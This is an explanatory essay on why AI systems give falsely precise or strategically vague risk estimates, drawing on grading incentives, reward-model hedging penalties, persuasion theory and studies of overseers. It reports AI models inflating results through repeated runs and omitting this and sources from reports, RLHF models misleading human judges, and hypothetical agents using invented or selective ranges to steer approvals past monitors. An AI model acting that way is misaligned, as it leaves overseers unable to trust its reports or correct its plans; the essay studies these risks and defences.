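A test can discourage a model from expressing doubt even when no rater is involved. Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average and declining to answer scores none, so guessing gives a higher expected score however small *p* is.

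Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. One declines to answer the remaining 400 and scores 60%. The other guesses on those 400, gets 40 right and scores 64%. A ranking by score puts the guessing model first, although it gave 360 wrong answers and the other model gave none.

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended this argument to cases where a model does not know exactly how its answer will be graded. They assumed only that every possible grader gives zero for declining and a full mark for at least one answer. Some answer then has a positive chance of earning a point, whichever graders the model thinks it might face, so declining is never the best choice.

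Ambiguity aversion plays no part in this, because even a maxmin test-taker has no reason to decline to answer. If they think a guess has between a 2% and a 14% chance of being right, guessing is worth at least 0.02 points and declining is worth zero. If the lowest chance is zero, the two options are equally good.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed the tests used in popular rankings and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for stating uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give none, among them GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Some tests also reward bluffing by using another language model as the grader. Kalai and colleagues point out that these graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

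A test score affects a model when developers keep the version that scores best, or when they use automatic right-or-wrong marks as the reward in training. Both practices can also encourage false precision. If the answer key gives a single number, the marker has no obvious way to credit "between 2% and 14%", so a model scores higher by answering 8%, even if its evidence supports only the range.

Kalai and colleagues also showed that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, sets a minimum rate of confident falsehoods. Grading doesn't create these errors, but right-or-wrong grading removes the reason to flag them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats this account and the one based on human feedback as complementary, and notes that different explanations call for different remedies. If raters cause the problem, a developer has to change the ratings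 or correct the reward model, but better raters won't help if the cause is grading, because guessing will still score higher on average than admitting doubt.

### What exactly the penalty is on

Unlike a direct answer, a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" states low confidence, leaves the degree of doubt vague and adds words that may not help the reader. A rater could dislike any of these, but only the vagueness is related to ambiguity aversion.

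| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of width | ranges of different widths around the same midpoint | none |
| Dislike of low confidence | the same answer with a high or a low confidence score | Leng and colleagues found a bias towards high scores |
| Dislike of unhelpful wording | a plain answer against one with a phrase that adds no doubt | Zhou and colleagues found a preference for plain text |
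| Grading rules | the same model under rules that do and don't give credit for declining | Kalai and colleagues proved that right-or-wrong marks favour guessing |

The experiments with confidence scores give the clearest evidence that reward models penalise low confidence. The models rate a response higher when it states a confidence of 9 out of 10 than when it states a 2. The width of a range cannot explain the difference, because both scores are equally precise. Extra wording cannot explain it either, because both versions contain the same number of words.

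In the test with capital cities, adding a strengthening phrase to a plain opening lowered the score by 3.21 logits, and replacing that phrase with a weakening one lowered it by another 2.68. More than half of the total penalty on weakened openings came from having any such phrase at all. If scores simply rose with confidence, the strengthened openings would have scored highest. The raters also preferred plain texts to strengthened ones, perhaps because "I'm 100% certain" sounds pushy or adds nothing.

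The length of a hedge is probably a minor factor in the penalty. Fein and colleagues found that DeBERTa scored long answers higher and several newer reward models scored them lower, yet all five models scored hedged answers lower. They also removed most of the penalty without retraining. They compared a reward model's internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, took the average difference, and subtracted that component whenever the model scored an answer. Hedging a right answer then lowered accuracy by an average of less than two points in three of the models and raised it slightly in the other two. Accuracy on a broad test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. Removing the penalty would probably have done more damage if it had reflected a careful judgement of each answer's quality, so it looks more like a simple association between certain phrases and low scores.

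None of these experiments varied the width of a range, so they cannot show that raters or reward models are averse to ambiguity. Researchers could test for this as they could with overseers, by keeping the estimate at 8% and widening the range around it. They would ask raters to choose between two answers that differed only in their range, and to say which was more likely to be accurate. Raters who chose the narrower range without thinking it more accurate would be showing a dislike of wide ranges.

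A researcher could run the same test on a reward model in minutes by swapping the numbers and comparing the scores. If the reward model preferred "8%", that preference would be enough to train a model towards false precision, whatever caused it. But it would reveal little about people, because a reward model can learn a preference from its data that no rater intended.

### When a language model does the grading

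Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to compare or mark answers, so how these models respond to ambiguity could matter too. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave several small open models a version of Ellsberg's two-urn problem. In one form of the question, one urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, the other held 50 in an unstated proportion, and drawing red from the chosen urn won $30. The researchers varied the prize, the wording and the order of the options.

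Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time. Tak and colleagues describe this ambiguity aversion as far stronger than is typical in people. In the experiment by Kocher and colleagues, 61% of people chose the known bag. One model, a version of Olmo3 tuned to follow instructions, seemed neutral, but its choices depended mostly on the order in which the options appeared.

These choices don't show how strongly the models prefer known odds. Like the people in that experiment, the models had to pick one option even if they were nearly indifferent, so a model with only a slight preference for known odds could pick the known urn every time, even if an extra cent would make it switch. Offering a larger prize for a win from the unknown urn would show how strong the preference is. In the example question, red was also the only winning colour, so a model that estimated fewer red balls than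 black in the unknown urn would choose the known one without any aversion to ambiguity. Ellsberg avoided this problem by asking about bets on both colours. The models may also have picked up the usual human answer to Ellsberg's problem from their training data, where it appears many times.

The result is still notable because the same models could be quite consistent in other choices. When Qwen3-4B, one of the models, reasoned before answering, it chose between a sure sum and a gamble almost exactly by expected value. It showed little distortion of known probabilities and little loss aversion, yet it still preferred the known urn. This preference was also easy to shift. Adding a pattern associated with sadness to the model's internal activity made it choose the known urn less often, but asking it to act sad made it do so slightly more often.

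Human feedback might be one source of such preferences. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models from 2023 and 2024 questions that psychologists had used to study human biases. On six questions about preferences, larger and newer models gave more humanlike answers and fewer rational ones. Claude 2 mostly gave the irrational answer typical of people on one question, the small Claude 3 Haiku on three and the large Claude 3 Opus on four. On ten questions about beliefs, larger and newer models gave more rational answers and fewer humanlike ones, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback helps explain the humanlike preferences, but they did not test this. If they are right, a model could pick up human attitudes from ratings and pass them on to the next model by rating its answers.

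An AI grader that favoured precise answers as consistently as these models favoured the known urn would create far more pressure to give such answers than a group of people would. Suppose graders compare answers that give a single number with equally good ones that give a range. If they choose the single number 61% of the time, the penalty on ranges is 0.45 logits. If they choose it 95% of the time, the penalty is 2.9 logits. With β at 0.5, a model that gave ranges 50% of the time before training would give them 29% of the time after training in the first case and 0.3% in the second.

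Human raters also disagree with one another. In the Dutch panel, nearly as many people tended to seek ambiguity as clearly avoided it, so their preferences would partly cancel out in a large set of ratings. Copies of one AI grader all share the same leaning, so it does not cancel out even across a thousand copies.

This assumes that a model's choice between urns carries over to its judgement of a text, which these studies did not test. Tak and colleagues' models were choosing between gambles, whereas a grader wins nothing from the answer it picks. A grader instructed to reward honest uncertainty might prefer the answer that gives a range. The models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters in most tests, so larger graders could behave differently.

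### Models that persuade and overstate

If training rewards approval, a model may become better at winning approval without becoming better at the task. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward model's scores. Before and after the training, they gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether the model's output was correct. The tasks were answering questions about long texts and writing computer programs.

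The training made the models more convincing but no better at either task. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. Wen and colleagues had not instructed the models to deceive anyone, and they called the effect unintended. The models are now old. The experiment also did not measure hedges or ranges, so hiding doubt is only one way the outputs may have become more persuasive. The result is still relevant to oversight because the judges worked under a time limit, and an overseer with a queue of proposals may have no more time than they did.

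Much more capable models still overstate their results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reported a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch AI compared their methods with a method recently published by human researchers, which neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gains on a generous reading, and 15% after allowing for its slower training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

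The models' own reports gave a better impression. When progress stalled, both repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a method look better than it was. If chance alone moves a run's result by about one point (one standard deviation), the best of ten runs will be 1.5 points too high on average. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and only for some of the measures, while Sol's report left them out.

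An overseer could easily miss this false precision. A fair report would have given the spread of results across all the runs, which would have shown that the apparent gain might be due to chance. The models instead presented only the best result, hiding a wide range with a disappointing midpoint. The reports also overstated the methods' originality. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue, but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both.

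Owen and Bye think the repeated runs were probably an attempt to raise the score by exploiting how the task measured success, since the models recognised the effect in their notes. Owen and Bye could not tell how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, and they did not trace the behaviour to human ratings or right-or-wrong tests. The case therefore shows that capable models overstate their results, but not which part of training taught them to.

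Newer models did not report their work much more openly. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the human researchers' paper, got the best score by rebuilding part of their method, but its report omitted the source of the idea. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main contribution, although that change accounted for little of its score. The researchers found this out only by checking the work behind each report, which an overseer who approves a plan from a summary would rarely have time to do.

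## When a system could gain by being vague

Training can teach a model to leave out its doubts, but an agent could also influence an ambiguity-averse overseer by adding some. An agent that seeks approval for plan B gains by reporting only the best estimate, 8%, rather than the range of 2% to 14%, because the overseer then compares 8% with plan A's 10%. An agent that prefers plan A gains by reporting the range, and could even invent one. If the evidence pointed to exactly 8%, reporting "5% to 11%" would still make a maxmin overseer choose plan A.

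An agent has the same reason to be vague if it prefers the safe default to any change, or wants the overseer to reject a rival system's proposal. In each case it gains by being precise about the option it favours and vague about the alternatives, which can include doing nothing. For example, an agent would push an ambiguity-averse overseer towards approving its plan if it gave a single number for the plan's risk and a wide range for the risk of leaving the old database alone.

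These incentives may reverse when harm is likely, because people facing a probable loss avoid vague odds less and sometimes seek them. In the example of the crashed database, an agent that favoured the riskier rescue attempt might do better to report the chance of losing the data as "70% to 90%" than as 80%.

| | Harm is unlikely | Harm is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wants the plan approved | give one number | give a range |
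| Agent wants the plan refused | give a range | give one number |

The right-hand column rests on weaker evidence, since only some experiments found that people prefer vague odds for likely losses.

Vagueness is also harder to expose than lying. If an agent claims a 4% risk for a plan that loses data 8% of the time, the roughly eight losses expected in the first hundred runs will cast doubt on the claim. A range of 2% to 14% fits nearly any result the overseer is likely to see.

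### Messages whose meaning nobody knows

An agent could also be vague about what its messages mean, which economists study as *ambiguous persuasion*. A sender who hopes to influence a receiver's choice commits to a way of producing messages, but leaves it unknown which of several rules links the messages to the facts. Economists compare the result with the best the sender could do under *Bayesian persuasion*, where the sender uses one rule whose probabilities both sides know.

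Cheng (2021), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, gives the example of a politician who wants a voter to keep the status quo. The same problem can arise when an overseer decides whether to approve an agent's plan. Suppose a new plan is equally likely to be good or bad. A good plan is worth 2, a bad one −1, and the default 0. Without further information, approving is worth 0.5 on average, so the overseer approves, although the agent would prefer a refusal.

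With precise messages, the agent can do the following:

1. The overseer refuses when the chance *q* that the plan is bad makes 2(1 − *q*) − *q* zero or less, so *q* has to be at least 2/3. (If the two options are equally good, the theory assumes that the overseer does what the agent prefers.)
2. The agent commits to a test that flags every bad plan and half of the good ones, so it raises a flag 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 of the time.
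3. After a flag, the chance that the plan is bad is (1/2)/(3/4), or 2/3, which is just enough for a refusal.
4. If the test flagged more of the good plans, the chance after a flag would fall below 2/3 and the overseer would approve anyway.

With precise messages, the agent can therefore get the default at most three quarters of the time. Now suppose the agent uses a test that always correctly identifies whether the plan is good or bad and shows the result as an amber or a blue light, but nobody knows which colour means "bad". When the overseer sees amber, the plan is either certainly good or certainly bad, but the overseer can't tell which. An overseer who assumes the worst case after each message values approval at −1 and refuses. The same is true for blue, so the agent gets the default every time. This is called dilation, in which a message turns a known risk into a vague one.

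### Why planning ahead defeats them

The overseer could instead choose a response to each colour before the light comes on.

| Plan made in advance | Value if amber means "good" | Value if amber means "bad" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve after either colour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Approve only after amber | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Approve only after blue | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Refuse after either colour | 0 | 0 | 0 |

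Even under the maxmin rule, the best plan is to approve after either colour. A dynamically consistent overseer keeps to this plan, so they ignore the light and lose nothing. The agent then does worse than it would have with precise messages, because the overseer never chooses the default, whereas precise messages would have led them to choose it three quarters of the time.

Cheng proved a general version of this result. If both sides follow the maxmin rule and the receiver acts as planned, ambiguous messages never leave the sender better off than precise ones. The receiver's best plan against a set of possible rules is also a best response to a single rule, which is either in the set or a mixture of rules in it. In the example, that rule makes each colour equally likely to mean "good" or "bad", so the light carries no information. The sender could announce this rule and get the same behaviour.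 A sender that judges its own prospects by the worst case therefore has no reason to prefer the ambiguous version.

The odds in this example are known before the message, but an overseer of plan B would start with only a vague idea of the risk. Cheng (2025), in *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity*, found that the sender still gains nothing when the odds are ambiguous from the start, though the proof covers only choices with two possible states of the world and two actions.

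Cheng cites the experiment by Shishkin and Ortoleva, which used messages of this kind, as strong evidence that most people behave like the overseer who plans ahead. But nearly a third of the ambiguity-averse participants valued their bet less after the message, so a sizeable minority might be open to this kind of influence. No sender in the experiment was trying to exploit the participants, and they might have been more suspicious if one had been.

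### Casting doubt on a rival

Cheng was responding to *Ambiguous Persuasion* (Beauchêne, Li and Li, 2018), which began this line of research and assumed that receivers judge each message as it arrives. Its main example is a drug company that wants doctors to prescribe its brand-name drug over a cheaper generic. Beauchêne, Li and Li had in mind a 2014 dinner for health professionals in Ontario, sponsored by the drug company Merck, which included a talk on whether generics are really equal.

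Suppose an effective treatment is worth 10 to the doctor and an ineffective one 0. The brand-name drug always works but costs 4 more than the generic, which has a 20% chance of being ineffective. The generic is then worth 8 on average and the brand-name drug 6. The doctor switches to the brand only when the chance that the generic is ineffective reaches 40%, so with precise test results the company can persuade the doctor at most half the time. If the company instead publishes data that support two opposite readings, a maxmin doctor values the generic at 0 after any result and always prescribes the brand. The doctor gives up 2 per patient on average and learns nothing from the data.

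An agent that compares its own plan with a rival's could similarly publish a benchmark of the rival without explaining whether a high score is good. Unlike the doctor in the model, the overseer could ask what a high score means.

Beauchêne and colleagues also describe a subtler case, in which the company sells an old drug and a new one that is equally likely to be good or poor.

| | Doctor's payoff if the new drug is poor | Doctor's payoff if it is good | Company's payoff |
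|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's generic | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Company's old drug | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Company's new drug | −1 | 3 | 1 |

The doctor prescribes the new drug if it has at least a 3/4 chance of being good, the generic if that chance is below 1/4, and the old drug in between. With precise messages, the company's best test leaves that chance at 1/4 or 3/4, equally often. The doctor prescribes the new drug half the time and the old drug otherwise, so the company averages 1/2.

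A more revealing test would leave the chance that the new drug is good at either 0 or 3/4. The result would be favourable two thirds of the time, but after an unfavourable one the doctor would know that the new drug is poor and prescribe the generic, so the company would average only 1/3. Now suppose the doctor cannot tell which of the two tests produced an unfavourable result. The chance that the new drug is good could then be either 0 or 1/4. At 1/4 the generic is worth 2, no more than the old drug, so a maxmin doctor is willing to prescribe the old drug. The company keeps the higher rate of favourable results without losing patients to its rival, and can average almost 2/3.

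The company is also averse to ambiguity in this model, and its scheme would yield only 1/2 if the weaker test turned out to be in use. Beauchêne and colleagues solve this problem with *synonyms*, different messages that lead the receiver to the same set of beliefs. For example, the company could print results in black or blue. A ball from an Ellsberg urn decides which colour the revealing test uses, and the weaker test uses the other. Whichever ball is drawn, the company runs the revealing test 99% of the time, so it averages about 0.665. But a doctor who reads a black report still considers both tests possible.

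A doctor who planned ahead could decide to treat both colours alike. They would then know that 99% of reports come from the revealing test, and would prescribe the generic after an unfavourable report. Pahlke (2019), in *A Note on Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Persuasion*, points out that the receiver's choices in this theory are generally not the ones they would have judged best before the message. Cheng notes that the predictions also change if people update by a different rule.

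### Three options instead of two

A sender that minds ambiguity less than the receiver can sometimes gain by being vague, even when the receiver plans ahead. Cheng called this gain an *ambiguity premium*. In *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (2024, revised November 2026), Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues used the smooth model to work out when such gains exist, and found that the sender can gain even if it is somewhat more averse to ambiguity than the receiver.

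In the opening example, a bank regulator designs a stress test and an investor chooses among three investments, which we can call defensive, growth and speculative. The banks are equally likely to be in bad or good health. Each cell gives the regulator's payoff, then the investor's.

| | Defensive | Growth | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks in bad health | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −4, 2 |
| Banks in good health | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | −4, −4 |

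The regulator wants the investor to choose between the first two investments according to the banks' health and never speculate. But the investor speculates if the chance of good health falls below 1/5. The regulator's best precise test therefore recommends "defensive" whenever the banks are in bad health and a quarter of the time when they are in good health. After that recommendation, the chance of good health is exactly 1/5, so the investor follows the recommendation. The regulator and the investor each get an average payoff of 1.25.

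Now let the regulator leave it ambiguous which of two tests is in use. One reveals the banks' health completely, and the other always recommends "defensive". The investor compares two plans:

| Investor's plan | Payoff under the revealing test | Payoff under the uninformative test |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the recommendation | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Speculate whenever it is "defensive" | 2 | −1 |

If both sides put the chance of the revealing test at 78%, an ambiguity-neutral investor would speculate, because speculating yields 1.34 on average and following the recommendation yields 1.28. An ambiguity-averse investor may prefer to follow the recommendation, because the payoff then depends less on which test is in use. For one smooth function φ, 78% is the highest chance at which the investor still follows it. The regulator then averages 1.28 instead of 1.25. The investor also does slightly better,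 and values the arrangement as much as a guaranteed payoff of about 1.27.

So the investor's aversion helps both sides here by letting the regulator reveal the truth more often. Cheng and colleagues proved that this holds generally when an ambiguity-neutral sender splits its best precise test into two tests, one of which both sides would prefer to the other. They also proved that a receiver who plans ahead never ends up worse off than with no messages, but a receiver who judges each message separately can end up worse off.

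With only two actions, the sender never gains from ambiguity if the receiver plans ahead. To gain, the sender needs the receiver to benefit from better information without making the best use of it. In the bank example, the investor does this by choosing the defensive investment when speculation would pay more on average. A receiver with only two actions has no such middle option, and can only use the information fully, ignore it, or do the opposite of the recommended action.

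A screen that offers only "approve" and "refuse" therefore protects an overseer who plans ahead. Adding "escalate" or a second plan removes the guarantee, though any advantage the agent then gains need not harm the overseer. Cheng and colleagues examined a class of choices in which the sender dislikes one option most, and the receiver takes any other option only when fairly sure that conditions suit it. Under some further conditions, they reached these results, where "gain" means doing better than with the best precise messages:

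| Situation | Overseer plans ahead | Overseer judges each message separately |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, and the agent favours the one with a known result | no gain | gain, if the overseer is averse enough |
| Two options, and the agent wants approval while refusal has a known result | no gain | no gain |
| Several plans, and the agent dislikes refusal, which has a known result | usually a gain | no gain |

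The first two rows fit the asymmetry in the choice between plans A and B. In a simple approval, ambiguity can help an agent that favours the safe default, but not one that wants the overseer to depart from it. The last row is less intuitive, because the agent can gain by being vague only when the overseer plans ahead.

### An AI system as the sender

These models don't include AI systems, and their results depend on assumptions that an AI system may not meet. One is that the sender does not know how the ambiguity will resolve. Beauchêne and colleagues imagine that a trusted third party draws the ball and runs the test out of everyone's sight. Cheng and colleagues showed that a sender loses its whole advantage if it already knows which test is in use and the receiver knows that it does.

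In the bank example, a regulator who knew the uninformative test was coming would expect only 0.5 from the ambiguous scheme, so would announce the best precise test instead and expect 1.25. An investor who saw the ambiguous scheme would therefore infer that the revealing test was in use, take "defensive" as proof of bad health, and speculate, and the regulator would then regret the scheme.

An agent that calculates a risk and then decides how to word it is usually in the informed regulator's position. An overseer who understands this can ask why the agent chose to be vague. But the result requires the overseer to know that the agent knows the risk. An overseer who thinks the agent is equally ignorant has no reason to see its vagueness as a choice.

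The sender must also commit to its way of producing messages before it learns the facts. A deployed model partly meets this condition, since its weights stay fixed between updates and similar situations tend to produce similar reports. But a developer can change the model or its instructions, and an overseer rarely sees a written rule for what a flag means. Commitment may not be essential, though. According to Cheng and colleagues, Kellner and Le Quement (2018) found that ambiguous messages may benefit both sides when senders cannot commit. The receivers in that study judged each message separately.

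Both sides must agree on which tests might be in use and how likely each is. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this agreement could come from limited past experience, or that readers can treat it as a convenient simplification. They also prove that small misunderstandings do not remove the sender's advantage. But an overseer who has never considered what an amber flag might mean has a larger misunderstanding, and might ignore the flag altogether.

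The models also cover a single decision, while overseers make many. If the colours in Cheng's approval example kept their meaning, one approval after an amber light would reveal the code, though an overseer who always refused might never learn it. An overseer who knew the code could approve only the good plans and earn 1 per decision on average, twice as much as by approving everything.

The theory also assumes that the sender has aims and calculates how to achieve them. An AI system might produce the same messages without either. Suppose a developer rewards a security agent only for avoiding incidents. Any wording that leads overseers to refuse risky changes would earn more reward, and training would make that wording more common, whether or not the agent had the goal of getting refusals. The known pressures from ratings and tests mostly favour confident answers instead. Strategic vagueness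 therefore seems more likely in systems whose reward depends on preventing harm than in general chatbots, but this is a guess based on the incentives.

### Ranges that contain the truth

Economists have run experiments on people who decide how vague to be, though people have some aims that an AI system may lack. A person's reason to hide a number can depend on the number itself. *Hiding an inconvenient truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2011) describes a game in which two players contribute in turn to a shared project, and only the first knows whether its value is low, intermediate or high. At the intermediate value, the players face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both gain if both contribute but each gains more by holding back. The first player has a reason to hide the exact value only in that case.

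In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) tested how senders use ranges and how receivers read them. They had 158 people in Munich play 15 rounds, each time with a random partner. The sender saw a whole number from 0 to 5, and the receiver tried to guess it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more the higher the receiver guessed. In one group, senders could give any range that included the true number. In the other, they had to give the exact number or stay silent.

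A sender can best exploit a trusting receiver by giving a range from the true number up to 5. A sender with a 2 would say "2 to 5", and a receiver who took the midpoint would guess 3.5. A sceptical receiver would guess 2, reasoning that a sender with a higher number would have said so. For every number from 2 to 5, senders most often sent the message that would best exploit a trusting receiver. Senders with a 1 stayed silent more often than they gave a range.

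Receivers fell into two main groups, one guessing the bottom of the range and the other the midpoint. In the treatment with ranges, Deversi and colleagues classified about half of the receivers as naive because they chose the midpoint fairly often. On average, guesses were a quarter of the way up the range, while the true number was only 13% of the way up. Receivers became more sceptical over the rounds, as they saw the true numbers.

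Requiring precise numbers led senders with low numbers to disclose less often. They disclosed something 75% of the time when they could give ranges and 51.5% of the time when they could not. Naive receivers still made significantly smaller errors under the precise rule. The improvement across all receivers was not statistically significant unless the researchers counted only the rounds in which senders behaved as the theory predicts.

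An agent that seeks approval for a plan with a small risk may still gain from reporting a range if its overseer is not cautious enough. If the agent estimates plan B's risk at 14%, it could truthfully report "between 0% and 14%". An overseer who takes the midpoint sees a 7% risk and prefers plan B to plan A. A maxmin overseer assumes 14%, which matches the agent's estimate, and chooses plan A.

The worst case is a good guess in this setting because the sender knows the truth and picks the range. An agent that honestly reports the limits of its evidence gives the overseer no such reason to assume the worst. Unlike most AI overseers, receivers in the experiment knew the senders' incentives exactly and saw the answer after every round. Many still guessed the midpoint of the range, and overseers who know less about an agent's incentives might do so more often.

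### Vague answers from deployed models

There is much less evidence that AI systems use vagueness strategically. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) lists ten kinds of "hidden intentions", covert patterns in a model's answers that can steer what users believe or do. One is *strategic vagueness*, which the paper defines as answering complex or controversial questions with ambiguous or overly cautious language, such as "some experts believe" or "many factors could be involved", which lets a model avoid making a claim that anyone could check. This definition covers unclear wording more than ranges of probability.

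To find out whether the ten patterns occur in real systems, the researchers wrote five prompts for each pattern and gave them to three publicly available models. Three people judged the answers. Every model showed each of the ten patterns, including vagueness, in at least one answer. The same prompt did not always produce the same behaviour.

The researchers chose prompts likely to bring out each pattern and aimed only to show that the patterns exist. We therefore can't infer from the results how often models answer vaguely in ordinary use, or why they do. A model might answer "it depends" because the answer does depend on something, because training made it cautious about controversy, or because vague answers had received more reward. The researchers also did not test whether the vague answers changed anyone's decision, so they did not show that a model gained anything by giving them.

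Srivastav and colleagues also tested whether other language models, acting as judges, could detect hidden intentions. They had two small models answer 4,000 prompts, with instructions to include an obvious example of one of the ten patterns in half of the answers. Each judge read the answers under three conditions: with the pattern named, with definitions of all ten, and with only an instruction to look for manipulation. The table gives the share of innocent answers each judge flagged, then the share of hidden intentions it missed, averaged over the ten patterns.

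| Judge | Knew the pattern | Had all ten definitions | Had no definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10%, 12% | 29%, 9% | 19%, 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11%, 18% | 21%, 18% | 10%, 27% |
| o3 | 10%, 22% | 13%, 33% | 3%, 52% |

GPT-5.4 is much newer than GPT-4.1 but missed more of the hidden intentions in all three conditions. It flagged fewer innocent answers when it was given all ten definitions or none, but not when it was told the pattern. The misses are harder to explain away than the false alarms, some of which may have been correct because an answer could show a second pattern that the researchers had not labelled.

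Even with the better error rates, most of a judge's warnings would be wrong where manipulation is rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 answers contain a hidden intention. With GPT-4.1's error rates when it knew the pattern, a judge would catch about 9 of them but also flag about 99 innocent answers, so only 8% of its warnings would be right. With o3's error rates when it had no definitions, about 14% of the warnings would be right, but the judge would miss half of the real cases.

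These averages do not show how well the judges recognised vagueness in particular, which may be harder to detect than the other patterns. An honest agent and a strategic one can both report "between 2% and 14%", and a judge that reads only the report cannot tell whether the agent left out a better estimate.

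## Reports and approval rules that reduce the effect

A company that wants to reduce ambiguity aversion can change what the agent's report contains, what the agent gains from honesty, or how the overseer reaches a decision. A remedy works if overseers stop refusing plans just because the odds are vague, but still refuse plans whose best estimate of risk is too high.

### A best estimate, a range and a reason

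The easiest change is to put a best estimate next to the range, as in "about 8%, and probably between 2% and 14%". The risk is still ambiguous, but the overseer no longer has to guess which part of the range is most likely. In the smooth model, learning that the middle is likely should lead some overseers to accept plan B. A strict maxmin overseer would still consider only the 14%.

Van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a range beside an estimate reduced trust only slightly, but they studied official statistics and measured trust, not approvals. Nobody seems to have tested whether adding a best estimate to an AI system's range changes decisions. To get approval, an agent could also put its estimate near the bottom of an honest range, as in "about 3%, and probably between 2% and 14%". A company would catch this only by comparing many such estimates with outcomes.

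The agent could also explain why the range is wide. In *Yes, No, Maybe So*, Dreslin and Baweja (2025) had not yet run their own study, but they concluded from earlier research that people benefit most from information about uncertainty when a system explains why it is uncertain. In a 2020 experiment they describe, an AI assistant pointed out cases on which experts were likely to disagree and gave arguments for each answer. The experts then reviewed more of these cases, though how accurately they corrected the assistant depended on how relevant its arguments were.

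Giving a reason for uncertainty can help the overseer decide what to do next. "Nobody has tried this on the new version of the database" suggests a trial run, and "two checks disagreed" suggests looking at the checks. But a reason may also change how likely people think a failure is, as the message about randomness may have done in the insurance experiment by Asrzad and colleagues. An agent could exploit this by giving whichever reason gets more approvals, so the most useful reasons are ones the overseer can check, such as a missing test.

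### Accuracy on similar past cases

An overseer who doubts a precise "10%" needs to know how accurate the agent's earlier estimates were. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) describe a controlled study with 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI system's performance. Describing how the AI had performed on past cases like the current one improved decisions, and was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. Stating its overall accuracy, which they call the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions.

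Participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system better. By contrast, in the visual puzzles that Cohen and colleagues used, students rated the AI's probabilities as clearer than its explanations, but the probabilities did not make their answers more accurate. A company should therefore not choose a format just by asking overseers which they find clearest.

A small 2025 study gave health professionals similar information in visual form. It analysed data from 27 therapists, other health workers and students, who watched videos of stroke patients and judged how well they moved. Everyone used two versions of an AI assistant. One gave a numerical confidence score, and the other placed the patient on a map among the most similar cases, where users could see how the AI had performed on each one and how far therapists had agreed. People made the right decision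 74.3% of the time with the map and 66.1% with the confidence score.

The AI was right in 10 of every 14 cases, so anyone who always accepted its assessment would have scored 71%. People who saw the number scored lower than that, and people who saw the map scored only slightly higher. The two versions also calculated confidence differently, and the method used for the map was better at identifying doubtful cases, so the display may not explain all of the difference between the groups.

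Neither study isolates ambiguity aversion. A record on similar cases makes the AI's accuracy less ambiguous, but it also gives people a better estimate of the chance that a given answer is wrong. Either effect could improve decisions.

Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told people how the AI behaved on particular groups of cases. Accuracy rose in two tasks, one with reviews and one with birds, partly because people also relied on the AI more in the remaining cases, where it was more accurate. In another task, people were already right about 90% of the time and had little room to improve.

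A record of similar cases is unreliable when the cases are few. Suppose the agent has done four similar migrations and lost no data. A plan with an 8% risk of data loss would succeed four times in a row about 72% of the time, so this record doesn't show that the risk is zero. A company could combine the four jobs with the agent's general record. If it counted that record as 25 jobs with two losses, the estimated risk would be 2/29, or about 7%. Cabitza (2026), in *Calibration-informed metrics for instance-level predictive reliability in medical AI*, used this kind of smoothing for single medical cases and found that it made estimates more stable when the local evidence was sparse or misleading.

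If the agent chooses which cases count as "similar", it can leave out the failures, so the company should define similarity before seeing the proposal.

### Giving the overseer less detail

A company could also show its overseers less information. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan specialists to approve or deny simplified versions of real applications, with a bonus of $0.10 for each correct decision. Some had no AI help, some saw an AI model's probability score, and the others learned only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

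The threshold recommended on theoretical grounds was 50%, the point at which someone relying only on the AI would start to approve. Specialists who saw only a yes or no based on that threshold were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the score.

Reporting less information can improve decisions because people misuse the details. Suppose an application scores 55%, so the specialist should approve it, but the specialist gives too much weight to a hunch and refuses. If the report shows only "above 50%", the specialist can't tell this application from one that scores 90%, and is more likely to approve it.

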